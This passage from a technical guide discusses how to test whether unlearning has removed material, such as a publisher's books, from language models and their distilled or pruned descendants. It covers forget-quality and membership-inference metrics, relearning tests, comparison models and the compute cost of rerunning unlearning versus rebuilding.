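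The language of an answer can distort the score in the same way. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) shows that unlearning a multilingual model with English data alone can make it answer in an unexpected language. A comparison with an English reference then counts the information as forgotten, even if the answer contains it. A language model on phones sold in several countries needs test questions and judges in each of its languages.

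Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, but they test only whether a model can pick the right answer from a list. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success, because it doesn't measure what a model writes freely. A test of the phone model should include both multiple-choice and open questions about the novels' plots.

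Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, measure probabilities instead of comparing answers. Their benchmark has 200 invented authors with 20 questions each. For each question, they calculate a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/length)

The exponents make the probabilities of answers of different lengths comparable. If the wrong answers have an average adjusted probability of 0.2 and the correct one has 0.8, R is 0.25. A model that was never trained on text about the author is unlikely to give the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, so its R should be closer to 1.

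The benchmark then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of R over all forget questions in the unlearned model with the distribution in an oracle. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, which TOFU calls forget quality. By convention, a p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

Passing this test is only limited evidence of unlearning. With the 40 questions of the smallest forget set, a model can pass even if the distributions differ by about 30 percentage points at some value of R. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points. A badly damaged model can also pass. Yin and colleagues found that all 14 ordinary unlearning methods failed the test on a 1-billion-parameter model. When they added their extra training stage, two methods passed, but with utility scores of only 0.07 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to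 1.

The result also depends on the wording of the correct answer. In an experiment from *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), unlearning raised forget quality, calculated with paraphrased answers, from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale. Yet the model still reproduced answers from the forget set in full. When the researchers used the original answers instead, forget quality fell to −31.05. A developer who uses this measure should calculate it with both wordings.

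### Membership inference

A model may no longer reveal anything from the books but still show that it once trained on them. MUSE tests this with Min-K% Prob, an attack that looks at the least likely tokens in each text. The attack tries to separate the forget set from similar texts that the model never saw. The AUC measures how well it does, with 0.5 for guessing. MUSE compares the AUC with an oracle's:

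PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_oracle) / AUC_oracle

In MUSE, a large negative PrivLeak means too little unlearning and a large positive one means too much. These signs imply that the AUC is the chance that a random forget text scores as less familiar than a random unseen text. If the oracle's AUC is 0.5 and the unlearned model's is 0.9, PrivLeak is 0.8, which papers usually write as 80. An attacker can then find the forget texts by looking for those that score as least familiar.

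Overshooting of this kind is common. *GROM* (2026) reports values above 100 on the news articles for NPO and gradient difference, compared with −3.80 for its own method. A value above 100 requires an oracle AUC below 0.5, which means that the deleted articles scored as slightly more familiar than the unseen ones even on the oracle.

A falling AUC therefore doesn't prove better privacy. On TOFU, Yin and colleagues' extra stage lowered the average AUC for 13 of 14 methods, but brought the AUCs closer to 0.5 for only six. On the news articles, the average distance from 0.5 rose from 0.028 to 0.228. Yin and colleagues define the AUC in the opposite direction from MUSE, so very low values indicate overshooting in their results.

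The choice of unseen texts matters too. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary strongly from one sample to another. MUSE divides its news articles at random, so the forget set and the unseen articles cover the same period. A publisher usually has to use books that came out after the model's training as the unseen texts, so the attack may detect differences in date or subject instead of membership. Running the attack on a comparison model that never learned from the publisher's books shows how much of the AUC comes from such differences.

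A distilled student may carry a trace of its teacher's data that tests on individual texts would miss. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) demonstrates this with image generators. As a group, the students' images resembled the teacher's training images more than they resembled comparable images the teacher had not used, though the students were trained on neither set. A publisher could try the same comparison with its whole catalogue, but nobody has shown that it works on text.

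### The descendant's own skills

TOFU tests utility with questions about other invented authors, real authors and general facts, which are increasingly distant from the forget set. This helps to show how far the damage spreads, but it does not test the tasks a particular descendant is built for, such as summarizing messages or using tools. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher on a benchmark and still differ in which inputs it gets wrong or when it declines to answer. The developer should compare the descendant with its own earlier version on its actual tasks, including rare ones.

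Some questions should mix material the model should forget with material it should retain. *FAME* (2025) summarizes research arguing that benchmarks look too optimistic because they separate forget and retain sets so cleanly. If a user asks the model to compare one of the publisher's novels with somebody else's, it should still be able to discuss the second book.

All versions of a model should be tested with the same evaluation code. Yin and colleagues measured the same 14 unlearned models with two evaluation programs and got an average utility of 0.44 with one and 0.27 with the other. A developer who switched programs between the "before" and "after" tests could mistake that gap for damage to the model.

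### When a relearning test teaches the answer

Fast relearning suggests that the material was still in the weights, but the test can also teach the model new information. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so could not have known its answers, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose considerably. They attribute this to patterns that the questions share. Each author has ten questions in this set, so this explanation is sound only if no author appeared in both the training and the test questions.

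Optimized prompts raise a similar problem. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on a set of biology questions and searched for a prefix that helped this copy answer them. The same prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though the original had not undergone unlearning. They argue that the prefix carried information into the model. It may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had, since 39.9% is well above guessing. So a rise in accuracy alone does not prove that unlearning failed.

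They recommend adding as little information as possible, and they cite a result from Łucki and colleagues that comes close to this. After RMU, a model answered 29.9% of hazardous biology questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on five examples from the retain set raised this to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five harmless examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

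The format and subject of the fine-tuning data also matter. Feng and colleagues found that models usually relearned from fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. Pal found that methods differ in how well they withstand fine-tuning on the forgotten subject and on unrelated subjects. For the phone model, one test should use chapters from the books and another ordinary customer data. Lee, Foote and colleagues varied the learning rate, data mixture and question format in seven attacks on Gemma, since a single weak attack could make any model look robust.

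### What to compare the descendant with

The best safeguard is to give the same fine-tuning or prompts to a model that never learned from the books. Only the difference between the two models then counts as evidence of hidden material. The comparison model needs to have the same size and architecture as the descendant, because a large model may learn new text faster than a small one.

For a pruned or upcycled descendant, this means repeating the pruning or upcycling on a base model trained without the books. For a distilled student, it can mean either training an oracle with the student's architecture directly on the filtered data or distilling a student from a teacher trained without the books. The second is the fairer standard for recall and membership tests, because distillation itself changes how much a model memorizes. The choice seems to matter less for relearning, since Lee, Foote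 and colleagues found that an oracle and a randomly initialized student distilled from it relearned at similar speeds.

Few developers can afford either, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that evaluations usually rely on substitutes. One cheap substitute compares the deleted books with similar new books that were never in the descendant's training data. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the descendant on half the chapters of the deleted books and another on half the chapters of the new books, then measures each copy's recall of the remaining chapters. If recall rises much faster for the deleted books, the descendant probably still contains them. The comparison is reliable only if the two sets of books are closely matched.

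With a comparison model, the developer can also calculate the robustness ratio that Lee, Foote and colleagues used for UNDO, which works for any route. A ratio of 0 means the material returns as easily as after ordinary unlearning, and 1 means it returns no more easily than in a model trained on filtered data.

The ratio is unreliable if relearning runs so long that every model recovers. Suppose overlap with the unseen chapters is then 0.52 after ordinary unlearning, 0.51 for a rebuilt student and 0.50 for the model trained on filtered data. The student's robustness is 0.5, but a change of 0.01 in its overlap would change that robustness to 0 or 1. A student can also get a high ratio because it is damaged. If overlap is 0.50 after ordinary unlearning and 0.20 for the model trained on filtered data, a student too broken to learn anything might have an overlap of 0.08 and a robustness of 1.4,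 so the ratio means little without the utility results.

### Signs of failure

Some failures are typical of one kind of descendant. The entries below on depth-expanded models and models with converted attention are inferences from how developers build them, not published findings.

| Descendant | Warning sign | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Student rebuilt from an unlearned teacher | Weak forgetting together with poorer general knowledge | Test the teacher, which may have lost too much |
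| Old student trained to imitate an unlearned teacher | Good answers, but recall returns within a few relearning steps | Compare with a student that started from random weights |
| Pruned model | Recall and ordinary skills fall together | Train a copy on clean text and see whether recall returns with the other skills |
| Depth-expanded model | Recall survives a correction to the original layers | Switch off the inserted layers one at a time |
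| Model with converted attention | Recall varies with the length of the opening | Use openings from 20 to several hundred tokens |
| Upcycled model | The router sends forget texts to different experts than before | Force these texts through the old experts, then through each of the others |

In an upcycled model, experts that process many forget tokens but few retain tokens, a mismatch that Xie and colleagues found, are a warning sign that can be detected before training starts.

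### Computing cost

As an illustration, suppose the phone model has 1 billion parameters and its teacher has 7 billion. As before, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes 2. Rerunning unlearning means training the phone model on 10 million tokens, while rebuilding the phone model means distilling on 100 billion tokens.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
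| Rerun: train the student | 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Rebuild: train the student | 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rebuild: run the teacher | 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Rebuild: total | | 2 × 10²¹ |

The rebuild takes about 33,000 times as much computation as the rerun. On a processor that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the rerun takes two and a half minutes and the rebuild about 58 days. Running the teacher accounts for 70% of the rebuild's computation.

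Tuning and testing narrow the gap between the rerun and the rebuild a little. If the developer tries six settings and then uses as much compute as one run on relearning tests, the rerun takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations and the rebuild takes about 4,800 times as many.

A full comparison model would take far more computation than either route. Training a 7-billion-parameter teacher without the books on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² operations, 42 times as many as the rebuild, and the developer would still have to distil a student from it. Anyone who had trained that student would release it instead of the old one. It makes more sense to test a route on small models first. One model of the size in Lee, Foote and colleagues' Korean experiment, with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, the same as 20 reruns on the phone model.

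### Handling requests in batches

A rebuild takes nearly the same amount of computation whether it removes one book or a thousand, so batching deletion requests lowers the computation per request. In a batch of 100, a rebuild takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per request, about 330 times as many as a separate rerun for each request. The two routes take equal computation at about 33,000 requests per batch, or 4,800 if every rerun includes tuning and testing, so computation alone will seldom justify a rebuild.

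Several descendants can share the teacher's computation if they use the same tokenizer and distillation text. Rebuilding five phone-sized students together takes 4.4 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 10²² for rebuilding them separately.

This arithmetic leaves out the damage that repeated reruns can do. Lee, Huang and colleagues found that NPO and task vectors coped poorly with large forget sets and with successive requests. Combining 100 requests into one rerun saves tuning and testing but creates a large forget set, while processing them one after another to keep each set small lets the damage build up. A rebuild starts afresh each time, although its teacher may have the same problem.

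Deadlines limit how long a developer can wait to fill a batch of deletion requests. Lee, Huang and colleagues give the example of two requests made 31 days apart. Under the 30-day limit they cite for the GDPR, the developer must process the first before the second arrives. One compromise is to rerun unlearning on each request as it arrives and rebuild every few months. With 100 requests between rebuilds, the reruns add 0.3% to the computation, or about 2% with tuning and testing. Until the next rebuild, however, someone with the weights may be able to recover the material.

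The final table compares the compute each route needs, using one rerun as the unit. The figures for the last two routes assume a million tokens of calibration text. All figures exclude the compute for unlearning in the base or teacher, except where noted.

| Route | Access needed | Relative cost | Strength of evidence | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun unlearning | Forget and retain sets; descendant's weights | 1, or about 7 with tuning and testing | Moderate: many tests on language models, few on inherited material | Relearning restores the material; in mixture-of-experts models, the router avoids it |
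| Rebuild from random weights | Unlearned teacher; distillation text; data for later training stages | About 33,000 | Good on relearning, but only for small models the same size as their teachers | The teacher is damaged or still reveals the material |
| Partial restart (UNDO) | As for a rebuild, plus the old weights | From about a fifth of a rebuild | Good in small models, mixed in a 2-billion-parameter one | The repair is too short, or too much of the old model survives |
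| Exact deletion in partitions (PURGE) | Teacher and student trained in partitions; all their data and checkpoints | About a fifth of a rebuild with four student parts, plus retraining part of the teacher | Strong guarantee, tested only on image classifiers | Shared pretraining or one unrecorded influence breaks the isolation |
| Aligned weight update | Unlearning update; base's activations; descendant's weights; calibration text | About 0.3 | Weak: tests mostly add skills instead of removing them | Part of the update is lost and passages survive |
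| Transferred direction | Direction from the base; both models' activations; calibration text | About 0.3 | Moderate for behaviours such as refusal, none for books | The weights keep the material, or related subjects suffer |
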